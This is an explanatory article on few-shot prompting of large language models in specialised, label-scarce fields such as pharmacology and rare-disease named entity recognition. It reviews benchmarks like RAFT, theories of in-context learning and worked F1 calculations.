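# Few-shot learning in large language models for specialised fields with little labelled data: what it achieves and what small test sets can show

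## What few-shot prompting is and why specialised fields use it

Few-shot prompting gives a large language model a task by placing a handful of worked examples in its input. Researchers also call it "in-context learning". A language model is a program that predicts which token (a word or piece of a word) comes next in a text. Its developers train it once on a very large body of writing, and the resulting numbers, called weights, stay fixed while people use it. The user supplies a text, called the prompt, and the model continues it. Few-shot prompting appeals most to people who have few labelled items, meaning items that a competent person has already marked with the right answer.

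Suppose a pharmacologist has several thousand sentences from medical case reports and wants to find those that report an adverse drug effect, that is, harm a medicine did to a patient. In zero-shot prompting, the prompt holds an instruction and the sentence in question, and nothing else. Few-shot prompting adds some sentences with their answers filled in:

> Does the sentence report an adverse drug effect? Answer yes or no.
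>
> Two days after starting the antibiotic, the patient developed a rash. → yes
>
> No regional side effects were noted. → no
>
> Her headaches stopped once she began the new tablets. → no
>
> His potassium fell to a dangerous level on the diuretic. →

The model continues from the last arrow. In classification tasks like this one, the software usually chooses the permitted label to which the model assigns the highest probability. The prompt above has three worked examples, so it is a 3-shot prompt.

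In fine-tuning, a training program runs the same labelled sentences through the model, compares the output with the labels, and adjusts the weights to make the right labels more probable. Afterwards, the prompt needs only the new sentence. Fine-tuning takes effort once, at the start, while few-shot prompting adds computation to every query because the model has to process the examples each time. Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, estimate that k examples multiply the computation for one item by about k + 1, although software that stores the processed examples can avoid much of the extra computation.

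Few-shot prompting became prominent with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights that OpenAI presented in 2020. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested it on more than two dozen datasets with no example, with one, and with as many as fitted into its 2,048-token input, typically 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, accuracy was 64.3% with no example, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. An earlier model had already been given tasks through its prompt, but it performed far worse than fine-tuned systems. Brown and colleagues found that the benefit from examples often grew with the size of the model. They were motivated partly by the fact that fine-tuning typically required thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for every new task, which nobody has for many useful tasks. They also found that GPT-3 still struggled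 with some tasks when given examples, including judging whether one sentence follows from another.

### Four counts of labelled items

The "8" in "8-shot" is k, the number of worked examples in one prompt. *Private PoEtry* (2026), a paper on protecting the privacy of such examples, puts the practically relevant range of k at four to eight. An 8-shot system can still depend on many more labelled examples than the eight in a single prompt.

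The example pool contains every labelled item from which the prompt's examples may come. Many systems search the pool afresh for each query and pick the items most similar to it, so two queries may get entirely different examples. Developers use a validation set to choose between prompts, models or settings. A test set serves only to measure the final system. Here is an invented case:

| Count | What the labels do | Number |
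|---|---|---|
| k | appear in one prompt | 8 |
| Example pool | supply the eight examples for each query | 500 |
| Validation set | decide between a dozen draft prompts | 200 |
| Test set | measure the final system | 150 |

This system is accurately called 8-shot, but it depends on 700 labelled items, with 500 in the pool that supplies the eight examples and 200 in the validation set. Measuring its performance takes another 150. A clinic with only eight labelled reports could copy the prompt's format, but it would have no pool to search and no good way to choose between the twelve drafts, so the published score is a poor forecast of the clinic's results. Researchers call a setting "true few-shot" when the few given examples are the only labels used for any purpose, including choosing the prompt.

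### Precision, recall and F1

Scores in this field are often F1 scores, because plain accuracy misleads when one answer is much commoner than the other. Suppose that 30 of the 150 test sentences report an adverse drug effect, and that the system's answers fall out like this:

| | System answers yes | System answers no |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse effect reported | 24 | 6 |
| No adverse effect reported | 16 | 104 |

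Precision is the share of the system's positive answers that are right, and recall is the share of the real positives that it found:

precision = 24 / (24 + 16) = 0.60

recall = 24 / (24 + 6) = 0.80

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.96 / 1.40 ≈ 0.69

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower value. A system with perfect precision and a recall of 0.10 gets an F1 of 0.18, while the ordinary average of the two is 0.55.

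Accuracy in the table is 128 out of 150, or 85%. A program that answered "no" to every sentence would reach 80% accuracy but find no adverse effects, so its F1 for the "yes" class would be zero. Many benchmarks report macro F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each class. The system in the table has an F1 of 0.90 on the "no" class and a macro F1 of about 0.80, compared with a macro F1 of 0.44 for the program that always answers "no".

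### Why labels are scarce

Expert time is the most obvious constraint. If a specialist needs ten minutes to label a case report and two specialists must read each one, 300 labelled reports take 100 hours of clinicians' time. In *RAFT*, Alex, Lifland and colleagues (2021) drew on their experience with users of Elicit, a research tool with a classification function. They found that people are willing to label about 50 items for a task with a few thousand unlabelled ones.

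*Small Data Explainer* (Hackenberg, Connor and colleagues, 2025) points out that collecting more data can be impossible or unethical, or can conflict with data minimisation, the principle that an organisation should gather no more personal data than its purpose requires. It also argues that whether a dataset is small depends on the question being asked. In its hypothetical example, a clinician has to set the dose of an enzyme replacement for a six-year-old with Gaucher disease, a rare genetic disorder. The patient registry may be the largest dataset on the disease and still include very few children under ten. Rare events also increase the work needed to obtain each useful label. If 2% of reports describe the complication of interest, an expert has to read about 500 to find ten.

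The fields with the most reason to try few-shot prompting also have trouble telling whether it worked, because the prompt examples and the test set must come from the same small supply of labelled data. A report used in the prompt cannot also be used for testing, because the model would already have the answer. With 60 labelled reports, a team might set aside 20 as possible prompt examples and keep 40 for testing. If a fifth of the reports are positive, the test set has about eight positives, and each one the system misses lowers recall by 12.5 percentage points.

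### The RAFT benchmark

Alex and colleagues built RAFT (Real-world Annotated Few-shot Tasks) to imitate this situation. It has 11 text classification tasks taken from real work. They include finding adverse drug effects in case reports, spotting sentences in which a court overrules an earlier decision, flagging unfair clauses in terms of service, and screening papers for a systematic review. Each task comes with instructions, 50 labelled items and no validation set. The test sets range from 150 to 5,000 items.

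The 50 items were chosen at random, because someone starting a new task cannot easily pick a balanced sample from unlabelled data. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts*, Schick and Schütze (2021) describe how a random sample can leave some classes with few or no examples. One task sorts bank customers' queries into 77 classes, so at least 27 classes have no example. In the systematic review task, 49 of the 50 items have the same label.

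For the GPT-3 entry, Alex and colleagues filled each prompt with the labelled items most similar to the query. They chose the number of examples for each task, from 5, 10, 25 or 50, by leave-one-out cross-validation: hold back one labelled item, predict it with the help of the others, and repeat for all 50. The same 50 labels thus served as both example pool and validation set. These are the macro F1 scores, on average and for five of the tasks:

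| | Average of 11 | Adverse drug effects | Overruling | Terms of service | Systematic review | Bank queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, zero-shot | 0.292 | 0.163 | 0.378 | 0.164 | 0.027 | 0.000 |
| Always the commonest class | 0.331 | 0.446 | 0.337 | 0.471 | 0.493 | 0.000 |
| GPT-3 with examples | 0.627 | 0.686 | 0.937 | 0.574 | 0.516 | 0.299 |
| Crowdworkers | 0.735 | 0.830 | 0.917 | 0.627 | 0.468 | 0.607 |

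Examples more than doubled GPT-3's average score, from 0.292 to 0.627, but the zero-shot average was below the score for always guessing the most common class. On the adverse drug task, constant guessing scores 0.446, which implies that about 19.5% of the test sentences are positive. Answering "yes" to every sentence would then score 0.163, exactly GPT-3's zero-shot result. The same calculation for the systematic review task gives 0.027, which also matches GPT-3's result. Very probably, then, zero-shot GPT-3 was giving the same answer to nearly every item on these two tasks. This version of GPT-3 had no special training in following instructions, and some of the improvement must come from examples that moved it off a constant answer, which doesn't show that it learned any pharmacology. A model that already follows instructions well should not be expected to improve as much.

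The crowdworkers' score of 0.735 comes from people who were not specialists. Alex and colleagues had five of them label each of 100 randomly chosen items per task and took the most frequent answer. The workers saw the same instructions and the same 50 labelled items as the automatic systems. They beat GPT-3 on eight of the 11 tasks. GPT-3 did better on overruling, where legal training helps, and on identifying research on AI safety. Alex and colleagues say that a lawyer would be the proper comparison for the overruling task.

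Later entries eventually passed the crowdworkers, mostly by fine-tuning on the 50 labels instead of prompting with them. Schick and Schütze scored 0.696 with PET, which combines written instructions with fine-tuning. SetFit, which fine-tunes a much smaller model, scored 0.713 (*Efficient Few-Shot Learning Without Prompts*, 2022). Liu and colleagues were the first to exceed the human figure, with 0.758. They called the result "super-human", which here means better than non-specialists on a crowdsourcing platform. The highest score in a comparison dated October 2023 was 0.773, which Aly, Shi and colleagues achieved with handwritten prompts in *Automated Few-shot Classification with Instruction-Finetuned Language Models* (2023). Their automated prompts scored 0.747.

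The test labels may not have been well hidden. Liu and colleagues wrote that the design made it impossible to cheat by looking at the test set, but Alex and colleagues reported that the labels for nine of the 11 tasks were publicly available elsewhere and that the rules only discouraged people from seeking them out.

RAFT no longer works as a public competition. In July 2024 a user reported that the leaderboard was broken (zhiminy, 2024, *The leaderboard is broken*), and the *raft-leaderboard* page of Ought, the non-profit behind the benchmark, still showed a runtime error in 2026. HELM, the evaluation suite from which *TART* (2023) took RAFT scores for larger models, is no longer actively supported either, and its test scenarios may break, according to its *Maintenance Mode Policy*. The scores above therefore describe models from 2019 to 2023.

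Researchers still use the data, which Ought still offers for download. *CAOS* (2026), a paper on statistical guarantees for predictions made from a single example, ran Llama2-7B, a model from 2023, on nine of the tasks. For each item, the method gives a set of labels that should contain the right one at least 90% of the time, and it reached that rate on seven of the nine tasks.

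## What examples in a prompt can and cannot teach a model

Examples probably stopped GPT-3 from giving the same answer to every input on some RAFT tasks, but that is different from teaching it something about drugs or contracts. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguish task recognition from task learning. In task recognition, the examples show the model which task the user wants, and the model does it using what it learned in training. In task learning, the model learns a link between inputs and labels from the examples that it did not have before.

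A model can easily recognise a sentiment task from film reviews followed by "positive" or "negative", because such text is common in training data. It could do so even if the labels were on the wrong reviews, since the texts and the two label words are enough to identify the task. Pan and colleagues define pure task recognition as the case where the prediction depends on which inputs and labels appear in the prompt, but not on how they are paired. Recognition doesn't help when a hospital sorts its reports into "3a" and "3b" by its own rule, so the model has to learn that rule from the pairs of reports and labels.

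### The Bayesian account

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, gave task recognition a mathematical form. A model that predicts the next word of a document does better if it can infer what sort of document it is reading. Biographies, for instance, tend to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", the same inference leads the model to continue "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". In simplified form:

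p(y | x, examples) = Σₜ p(y | x, t) × p(t | examples)

Here x is the new item, y is a possible answer, and t ranges over the tasks in the model's training. p(y | x, t) is the probability the model would give y if the task were known to be t. p(t | examples) is the weight on task t given the examples. By Bayes' rule, this weight is proportional to the task's weight before the examples multiplied by the probability of the examples under that task.

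Suppose a prompt has no instruction, and only two tasks fit its yes/no labels. Task A asks whether a sentence reports harm from a drug. Task B asks whether it mentions symptoms or side effects, even to deny them. The model starts with a weight of 0.2 on A and 0.8 on B. Under either task, the label that task calls for has probability 0.9. The new sentence is "She had a fever before treatment began", which is a "no" under A and a "yes" under B.

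| Latest example in the prompt | Fitting label under A | Fitting label under B | Weight on A | Weight on B | Probability of "no" for the new sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| The patient developed a rash → yes | yes | yes | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| No regional side effects were noted → no | no | yes | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| Her headaches stopped → no | no | yes | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.86 |

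For the second example, A gets 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and B gets 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.69 and 0.31. The rash example changes nothing because both tasks predict its label. Together the three examples raise the probability of the right answer from 26% to 86% without teaching the model any pharmacology.

In the formula, examples affect the answer only by changing the weight on each task t. The account therefore predicts large gains when a model can do the task but can't tell which task, labels or format the user wants. A clear instruction can also make much of this clear, in which case examples should add less. If the model doesn't know that a certain diuretic lowers potassium, p(y | x, t) is wrong even when t is the correct task, and examples that identify the task won't fix it.

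An unusual task also needs more evidence. If A had started at 0.001, it would have needed four examples on which the tasks disagree to overtake B. If the tasks disagree on only one item in ten, getting those four takes about 40 randomly chosen examples. A task with a starting weight of zero stays at zero however many examples the prompt contains.

Xie and colleagues proved that the model's error becomes as low as possible as the number of examples grows. The proof assumes that the task is among those in the training data and is sufficiently distinct from the others. They also showed that longer examples reduce error, because the input text also carries information about the task. Their experiments used small models and an artificial dataset, which left open how far large language models behave this way.

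### Experiments with wrong labels

The best-known early evidence for task recognition came from Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They put 16 examples in each prompt and replaced the correct labels with random ones. They tested six models, with 774 million to 175 billion weights, on 26 datasets, but used only six of the datasets for the two largest models. Random labels lowered performance by 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average of 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple-choice tasks.

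In a two-class task, half of all random labels are right by chance, so Min and colleagues also tried labels that were all wrong. In three of four comparisons, the models kept at least 92% of the benefit of having examples. In the fourth, performance fell by nearly 10%. Other changes lowered performance more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the label words with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points in models that predicted the label directly from the text.

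Three replies in 2023 showed that this account was incomplete. Pan and colleagues compared correct labels, random labels and abstract labels, such as numbers that they reassigned to the classes for each prompt. With abstract labels, a model can succeed only by learning from the pairs of inputs and labels in the prompt. Across 16 datasets, scores with abstract labels rose with model size and the number of examples, while scores with random labels stayed roughly flat. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model did as well with abstract labels as with correct ones. Scores with abstract labels rose less steeply on a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another.

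In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), a Google-led team swapped the labels in the examples, marking negative items "positive" and positive items "negative". Small models mostly ignored the swap. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, measured against the true labels, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it usually followed the examples. Models trained to follow instructions were less likely to adopt the swapped labels. The accuracy of Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, while that of its instruction-trained version never dropped clearly below chance.

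Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, measured the probability that models gave to the right answer, which can change substantially before accuracy does. Where correct labels helped, random labels almost always lowered this probability. They suggest that Min and colleagues missed much of the effect because they did not measure probabilities, always used 16 examples, studied mostly smaller models and included tasks on which performance was close to guessing.

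Kossen and colleagues also tested whether models could identify which of two of the paper's authors had written a private message, a task that could not have appeared in the training data. Llama 2 did significantly better than chance after seeing examples, which is good evidence that it learned the task from them. But when the labels in the prompt contradicted the predictions a model already tended to make, its performance usually levelled off before it fully followed the new rule. The same limit could apply in a specialised field with an unusual labelling rule.

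### When the labels shown override the meaning

Random labels still include every class, whereas Ming Liu's *In-Context Fixation* (2026) studied prompts in which every example has the same label. The six models had 0.8 to 8 billion weights and had not been trained to follow instructions. In the main task, the model reads a description such as "barks, fetches sticks" and answers "dog" or "cat". With eight examples all labelled "cat", the models got 0% to 12% of the dog items right, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. Liu also tested three of the models on tasks about sentiment, temperature and size. Across the four tasks, uniform labels lowered their scores by 64 to 100 points.

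One differing label in the prompt can change accuracy a lot. Qwen3-8B, the largest model in the study, got no dog items right when all eight labels were "cat", but 42% right when seven were. A single correctly labelled dog example raised accuracy from 0% to 100% if it came last in the prompt, but had no effect if it came first.

The Bayesian account can explain the uniform case, because eight identical labels are good evidence for the task "always answer cat". Liu therefore ran a version in which the examples were labelled with a mix of five nonsense words ("foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb"). The models gave these words 42% to 67% of the probability and gave "dog" less than 0.2%. Liu concludes that the models treat the labels in the examples as the only permitted answers. On this reading the Bayesian account fails, because varied nonsense matches no known task, so the models should still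 give the ordinary answer.

That argument is weaker than the experiment. "Answer with one of these words" is a task that a model could infer from eight examples, and someone who wrote such a prompt would presumably want one of those words. Liu also found that the middle layers of Llama-3.2-1B favoured the right answer before later layers reversed it, and argues that no Bayesian calculation would find the right answer and then discard it. But Xie and colleagues' theory describes only the final probabilities, not how the layers produce them.

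For specialised fields, the more useful finding comes from a four-class version of the task. When no example in the prompt had the label "dog", the probability of that answer on dog items was 1.6 to 9.4 times lower than with a balanced prompt. A small pool of labelled examples can easily leave a label out of the prompt. In RAFT, many of the bank query classes have no labelled example, and in the systematic review task only one labelled item differs from the rest, so eight examples drawn at random all have the same label 84% of the time.

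The effect may be much weaker in the chat models that most people use. An instruction-trained Llama model with 3 billion weights lost only 18 points with uniform labels when used in its normal chat format, and an instruction-trained Qwen model showed the reverse pattern. Liu tested no models with more than 8 billion weights.

### Whether this counts as learning

de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, argues that few-shot prompting does meet the mathematical definition of learning, but that models have a limited ability to learn unseen tasks this way. The experiments covered four models and nine tasks, with 1.89 million predictions per model, according to joshuaberkowitz.us' summary. As examples accumulated, the style of the prompt mattered less and less. Even prompts with scrambled instructions ended up nearly as good as readable ones, as TechTalks (2025) reported. The models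 relied on regularities in the prompt, which left them sensitive to test items that differed from the examples.

The way these models work also supports calling it learning. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) showed that, in the models' building blocks, processing a query together with its context is mathematically equivalent to processing the query alone with slightly different weights. The change lasts only as long as the prompt, and the equivalence doesn't guarantee that the temporary weights are good for the task.

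Models also seem to use different internal components to recognise a task and to learn it. Attention heads carry information from one part of a text to another, and *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) identifies different heads for the two functions. Disabling the recognition heads left the model unable to recognise the task, while disabling the learning heads mainly reduced accuracy.

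Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, find that few-shot prompting goes beyond memorising the training text but does not amount to an independent symbolic algorithm. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, argue from theory that a model's performance on any task in a prompt depends on the collection of tasks in its training data.

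Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, removed prior knowledge as far as they could by using strings of symbols generated from invented grammars. They tested whether 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion weights gave higher probability to new grammatical strings than to ungrammatical ones. Few-shot results differed widely between models and also depended on which tokens represented the symbols, although that choice doesn't affect the grammar. Fine-tuning was robust to the choice of tokens.

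Strict Bayesian inference does not fit all of this. In the worked example above, the order of the three examples does not affect the final weights, but Kossen and colleagues found that models give more influence to examples near the query. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on drawing expert knowledge out of language models, also cites evidence that the models' predictions violate a consistency condition every Bayesian learner must meet when the order of the data carries no information. The formula is still a useful guide to where examples are likely to help, but its exact probabilities shouldn't be taken literally.

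### Translating Kalamang from a grammar book

Kalamang is a recently documented language that was absent from the models' training data. Earlier work had suggested that a model could learn to translate it from a single grammar book in the prompt. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) split the book into its parallel examples (Kalamang phrases and sentences with English translations) and its grammatical explanations, and tested each part. Their test set combined two sets of 50 sentences. The scores below are for Gemini 1.5 Flash on chrF++, which rates a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short sequences of characters and words it shares with a reference translation.

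| Material in the prompt | Tokens | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Word list | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Parallel examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Parallel sentences with word-by-word glosses | 22,700 | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Small selection of parallel sentences | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

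Aycock and colleagues conclude that nearly all of the benefit comes from the parallel examples. The whole book scored only 0.7 points higher than the glossed sentences on translation into Kalamang, which is not a significant difference. The explanations doubled the score when they were the only help, but a plain word list did better with a ninth of the text. A small selection of sentences, about 800 tokens in total, scored highest on translation into Kalamang. Results were similar for Nepali and Guarani, two languages with some presence in training data.

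With 100 test sentences, the ranking of the rows with the closest scores could easily change. But the rise from 11 to more than 30 is too large to be chance, and it means the model used words that were not in its training data. The simplified Bayesian formula cannot account for this, because it treats the model's knowledge of each task as fixed. Models can look up information in the prompt and reuse it, if the prompt contains what the query needs.

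These scores are from 2024, and Aycock and colleagues chose Flash over the larger Pro model because of cost. Newer models may make better use of the explanations.

### Obscure programming languages

EsoLang-Bench (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tests models on five programming languages that hardly anyone uses. Brainfuck, for example, has only eight commands, each a single character, which operate on a strip of memory. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. The benchmark has 80 problems, ranging from adding two numbers to classical algorithms, and each can be set in any of the five languages. A program must pass all six tests to count as a solution. The best models solved all 80 problems when they could answer in Python or JavaScript.

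Sharma and Chopra gave five models the full documentation of each language and compared prompts with no solved programs and with three. These are the numbers of problems solved by all five models together, out of 400 attempts per language:

| | Brainfuck | Befunge-98 | Whitespace | Unlambda | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 8 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 3-shot | 9 | 17 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

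Sharma and Chopra report that examples raised scores by an average of 0.8 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.505). The scores in their results table imply an even smaller gain, from 26 to 31 solved problems in 2,000 attempts, or 0.25 points. The highest score under any method was 11.2%, which GPT-5.4 achieved on Befunge-98 when it could see the results of running its program and try again.

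The workshop abstract of *EsoLang-Bench* interprets this as a sign that examples mainly activate what a model learned in training. A contrasting experiment that Sharma and Chopra cite supports that reading. In Pyth, a language derived from Python, examples raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8%, presumably because models could draw on what they knew of Python. However, three short programs contain little of what a model would need to write a sorting routine in Brainfuck, so the *EsoLang-Bench* result is better evidence about prompts with three examples than about few-shot prompting in general.

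It is also weak evidence of what the models can do in these languages. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, June 2026) used the same problems in four of the languages, leaving out Unlambda. The models received no solved examples, but they worked as agents that could edit files, run programs without limit and submit up to three answers per problem. GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%, while Kimi K2.5, the weakest of the six agents, solved 11.3%.

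In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents often wrote Python programs that generated the required code. When they had to write Brainfuck directly, GPT-5.4 solved 29 of the 80 problems and Opus 27. Sharma and colleagues then tried to pass the strategy on to weaker agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems unaided, 12 with a written description of the strategy, and 64 with a small library of working helper code. Under the same three conditions, GPT-5.4 mini solved 5, 8 and 53. As with Kalamang, material the models could reuse directly helped far more than an explanation. However, the library contained no solved problems, so it was not a set of worked examples in the usual sense.

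### What examples can supply in a specialised field

Output format is the easiest thing to teach with examples. In one of Liu's experiments, the probability that the models began an answer with "very" rose from below 0.1% to between 74% and 98% once the examples used the labels "very positive" and "very negative". A few examples can also show that dates go in a certain order or that an empty field should read "none". If the scoring software rejects answers in the wrong format, such examples can raise a score a great deal without changing the model's knowledge of the subject.

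A model needs more examples to learn what labels mean. If a court archive codes its decisions as 0, 1 and 2, the model has to work out from the examples what each number stands for. In the experiments with abstract labels, large models could do this, and they improved with more examples. Each label needs to appear at least once, or the model may hardly ever use it. If a class has a plain name, putting that name in the prompt turns much of the problem into task recognition.

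Annotation conventions are the rules a dataset's labellers used to decide unclear cases, such as whether an abnormal blood test counts as an adverse drug effect if the patient felt nothing. A model can't work out a particular team's decision from medical knowledge, but it can learn it from an example. The example has to be an unclear case, because an obvious one, like the rash in the worked example, fits every version of the rule. If the rule affects one item in 20, eight examples drawn at random will miss it about two times in three. A team that has its rule in writing can put it in the instructions. A rule that contradicts the ordinary meaning of a label is harder to convey, since prompts tend to override a model's existing associations only in part.

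Examples can also supply local vocabulary. "MS" may mean multiple sclerosis in one clinic's notes and mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, in another's. One example can settle which is meant, just as the Kalamang word list supplied words that the model had never seen. A glossary can do the same without using up any labelled items. Missing knowledge of the field is much harder to supply with examples. An example in which one diuretic lowers a patient's potassium gives the model a fact about that drug, but the next report may be about a different one.

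## Gains and losses measured in specialised fields

In *Leveraging large language models for rare disease named entity recognition*, Xi, Deng and Wang (2026) measured how much worked examples help GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, find medical terms in texts about rare diseases. Experts had marked four types of term: rare diseases, other diseases, signs and symptoms. A sign is something another person can observe or measure, such as a heart murmur, while a symptom is something the patient feels, such as nausea. Many terms fall near the boundaries between these types, so a model has to follow the annotation conventions as well as know medicine.

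### Terms in texts about rare diseases

The texts make up the RareDis corpus, 1,041 documents from the database of the National Organization for Rare Disorders. Xi and colleagues used 729 of them as the example pool, 104 for validation and 208 as the test set. In each prompt, they asked the model for one type of term and included a definition of that type and a rule against common mistakes, such as listing ordinary diseases as rare ones. They based these rules on errors they saw during validation. An answer counted as right only if it matched the experts' wording exactly.

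The team tried nine values of k, from 1 to 16, and three ways of choosing examples. The simplest method drew them at random from the pool for each test document. For the nearest-neighbour method, a separate program turned each text into a list of 3,072 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings got similar numbers. The team then gave GPT-4o the k pool documents closest to the test document. The cluster method sorted the test documents into 32 or 64 groups of similar texts and used the same examples, those closest to the group on average, for every document in a group.

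These are the best F1 scores, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| | Mentions in test set | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini | BioClinicalBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare disease | 1,088 | 0.702 (0.657–0.749) | 0.776 (0.735–0.814) | 0.837 (0.805–0.870) | 0.704 |
| Disease | 471 | 0.314 (0.249–0.376) | 0.518 (0.456–0.567) | 0.702 (0.658–0.745) | 0.491 |
| Sign | 1,061 | 0.392 (0.347–0.437) | 0.478 (0.432–0.517) | 0.541 (0.501–0.579) | 0.538 |
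| Symptom | 53 | 0.230 (0.146–0.316) | 0.223 (0.141–0.309) | 0.614 (0.500–0.738) | 0.648 |

GPT-4o-mini is a smaller version of GPT-4o, which the team fine-tuned on the 729 documents. BioClinicalBERT is a much smaller model trained on medical text. Its scores come from an earlier study that fine-tuned it on the same corpus and reported no intervals.

Examples raised the F1 score by 0.204 for ordinary diseases, 0.086 for signs and 0.074 for rare diseases. The gain for signs is 0.200 if the rest of the prompt stays the same, because the few-shot prompts included the definition and the rule, which lowered the zero-shot score from 0.392 to 0.278. For rare diseases, the definition and the rule raised the zero-shot score from 0.614 to 0.702, slightly more than the examples added afterwards.

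The large gain for ordinary diseases came mostly from recall. GPT-4o found only 22% of the diseases that the experts had marked with the full zero-shot prompt, and up to 51% with examples. One of the worked examples suggests why. For May-Hegglin anomaly, a rare blood disorder, the expected answer lists "inherited, blood platelet disorder" and "blood platelet disorder" as diseases. A doctor would probably not think to list these general descriptions, let alone include the word "inherited" in one of them, but a model can learn this annotation convention from similar documents.

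Scores depended heavily on how the team chose the examples. The nearest-neighbour method scored best for rare diseases, diseases and symptoms, and the cluster method scored best for signs. Random examples did worse than similar ones throughout. They barely improved on the zero-shot score for ordinary diseases, and for rare diseases the scores did not rise steadily with k.

Xi and colleagues also tried putting definitions in the prompt instead of examples. They took 6,860 entries from Orphanet, a reference database on rare diseases, and added the one or two most relevant. One entry raised the zero-shot F1 for signs by 0.030, but two entries lowered the score for rare diseases by 0.108. Most other differences were not statistically significant. The definitions probably added little to what GPT-4o had learned in training, and they did not indicate which words the experts would mark. Similarly,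 in translation into Kalamang, examples helped far more than explanations.

### Why examples did not help with symptoms

GPT-4o's main problem with symptoms was listing far too many. Its zero-shot scores are consistent with 30 correct answers and 182 wrong ones. Of the wrong answers, 101 exactly matched a sign the experts had marked in the same document, and the other 81 matched neither a sign nor a symptom. Removing all 101 would raise F1 to only about 0.38.

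The best few-shot scores imply about 33 correct answers and 214 wrong ones. The examples therefore helped GPT-4o find about three more symptoms, but it also made about 32 more mistakes.

The worked example for symptoms shows how hard it is to infer the boundary between symptoms and signs. In the example, children with a certain enzyme deficiency may experience vomiting, refusal to eat, progressive lethargy and coma, but the expected answer contains only refusal to eat and progressive lethargy. Vomiting and coma are presumably signs because someone else can observe them, but that is also true of refusing to eat. A model would need many such cases to work out how the experts separated the two, if they did so consistently. The corpus has only 396 symptom mentions in 1,041 documents, so many documents contain none.

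Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on 729 documents produced a much higher F1 of 0.614. The test set has too few symptoms to show whether few-shot prompting was slightly better or worse than zero-shot prompting, but the gap between 0.223 and 0.614 is too large to be explained by the small sample. GPT-4o-mini evidently learned something about the boundary from fine-tuning that GPT-4o did not learn from prompts with up to 16 documents.

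### How much of the rare-disease result holds up

Xi and colleagues present few-shot prompting as a way to get good results at a fraction of the labelling cost. Their experiment doesn't show this, because the similar examples came from the same 729 labelled documents that they used for fine-tuning. With k = 8, the cluster method could use up to 512 different documents for its 64 groups. The nearest-neighbour method could use even more, since it chose a new set for each test document.

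Both methods compare only the texts, so a team could choose the documents first and have experts label only those. This would save some labels, particularly with 32 groups and a small k, but the experiment did not test either method with a small labelling budget. The results for random examples come closest to the situation of a clinic with 16 labelled documents and no pool, and they show almost no improvement for ordinary diseases.

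The cluster method also needs the test documents in advance. It doesn't use their labels, so the test is still fair, and a team with a fixed archive could do the same. A hospital that processes reports one at a time would have to rely on earlier reports to group them this way.

Another problem is that the table reports the best scores on the test set, which favours few-shot prompting because more versions of it were tried. Each type of term had up to 36 few-shot versions (nine values of k and four ways of choosing examples, counting the two cluster sizes separately) and three zero-shot versions. The team also picked the best precision, recall and F1 separately, so the three scores may come from different prompts. For ordinary diseases, the published zero-shot precision of 0.545 and recall of 0.297 would give an F1 of 0.385, but the best F1 of any single prompt was 0.314.

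Xi and colleagues used paired tests only for the effect of adding definitions, not to compare zero-shot with few-shot prompting. The separate intervals for the zero-shot and few-shot scores overlap slightly for rare diseases and signs, but this doesn't rule out a real difference, because both scores come from the same 208 documents.

The improvement for ordinary diseases is well supported, because the two intervals are far apart and picking the best of 36 similar prompts is very unlikely to add 0.2 to an F1 score. The gain for rare diseases is probably real, though its exact size is less certain. Four examples were enough to reach 0.760, and the nearest-neighbour method beat 0.704 at almost every value of k, so the result does not depend on one lucky setting. For signs, all the methods that used similar examples did better than choosing examples at random, which supports a real but modest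 benefit.

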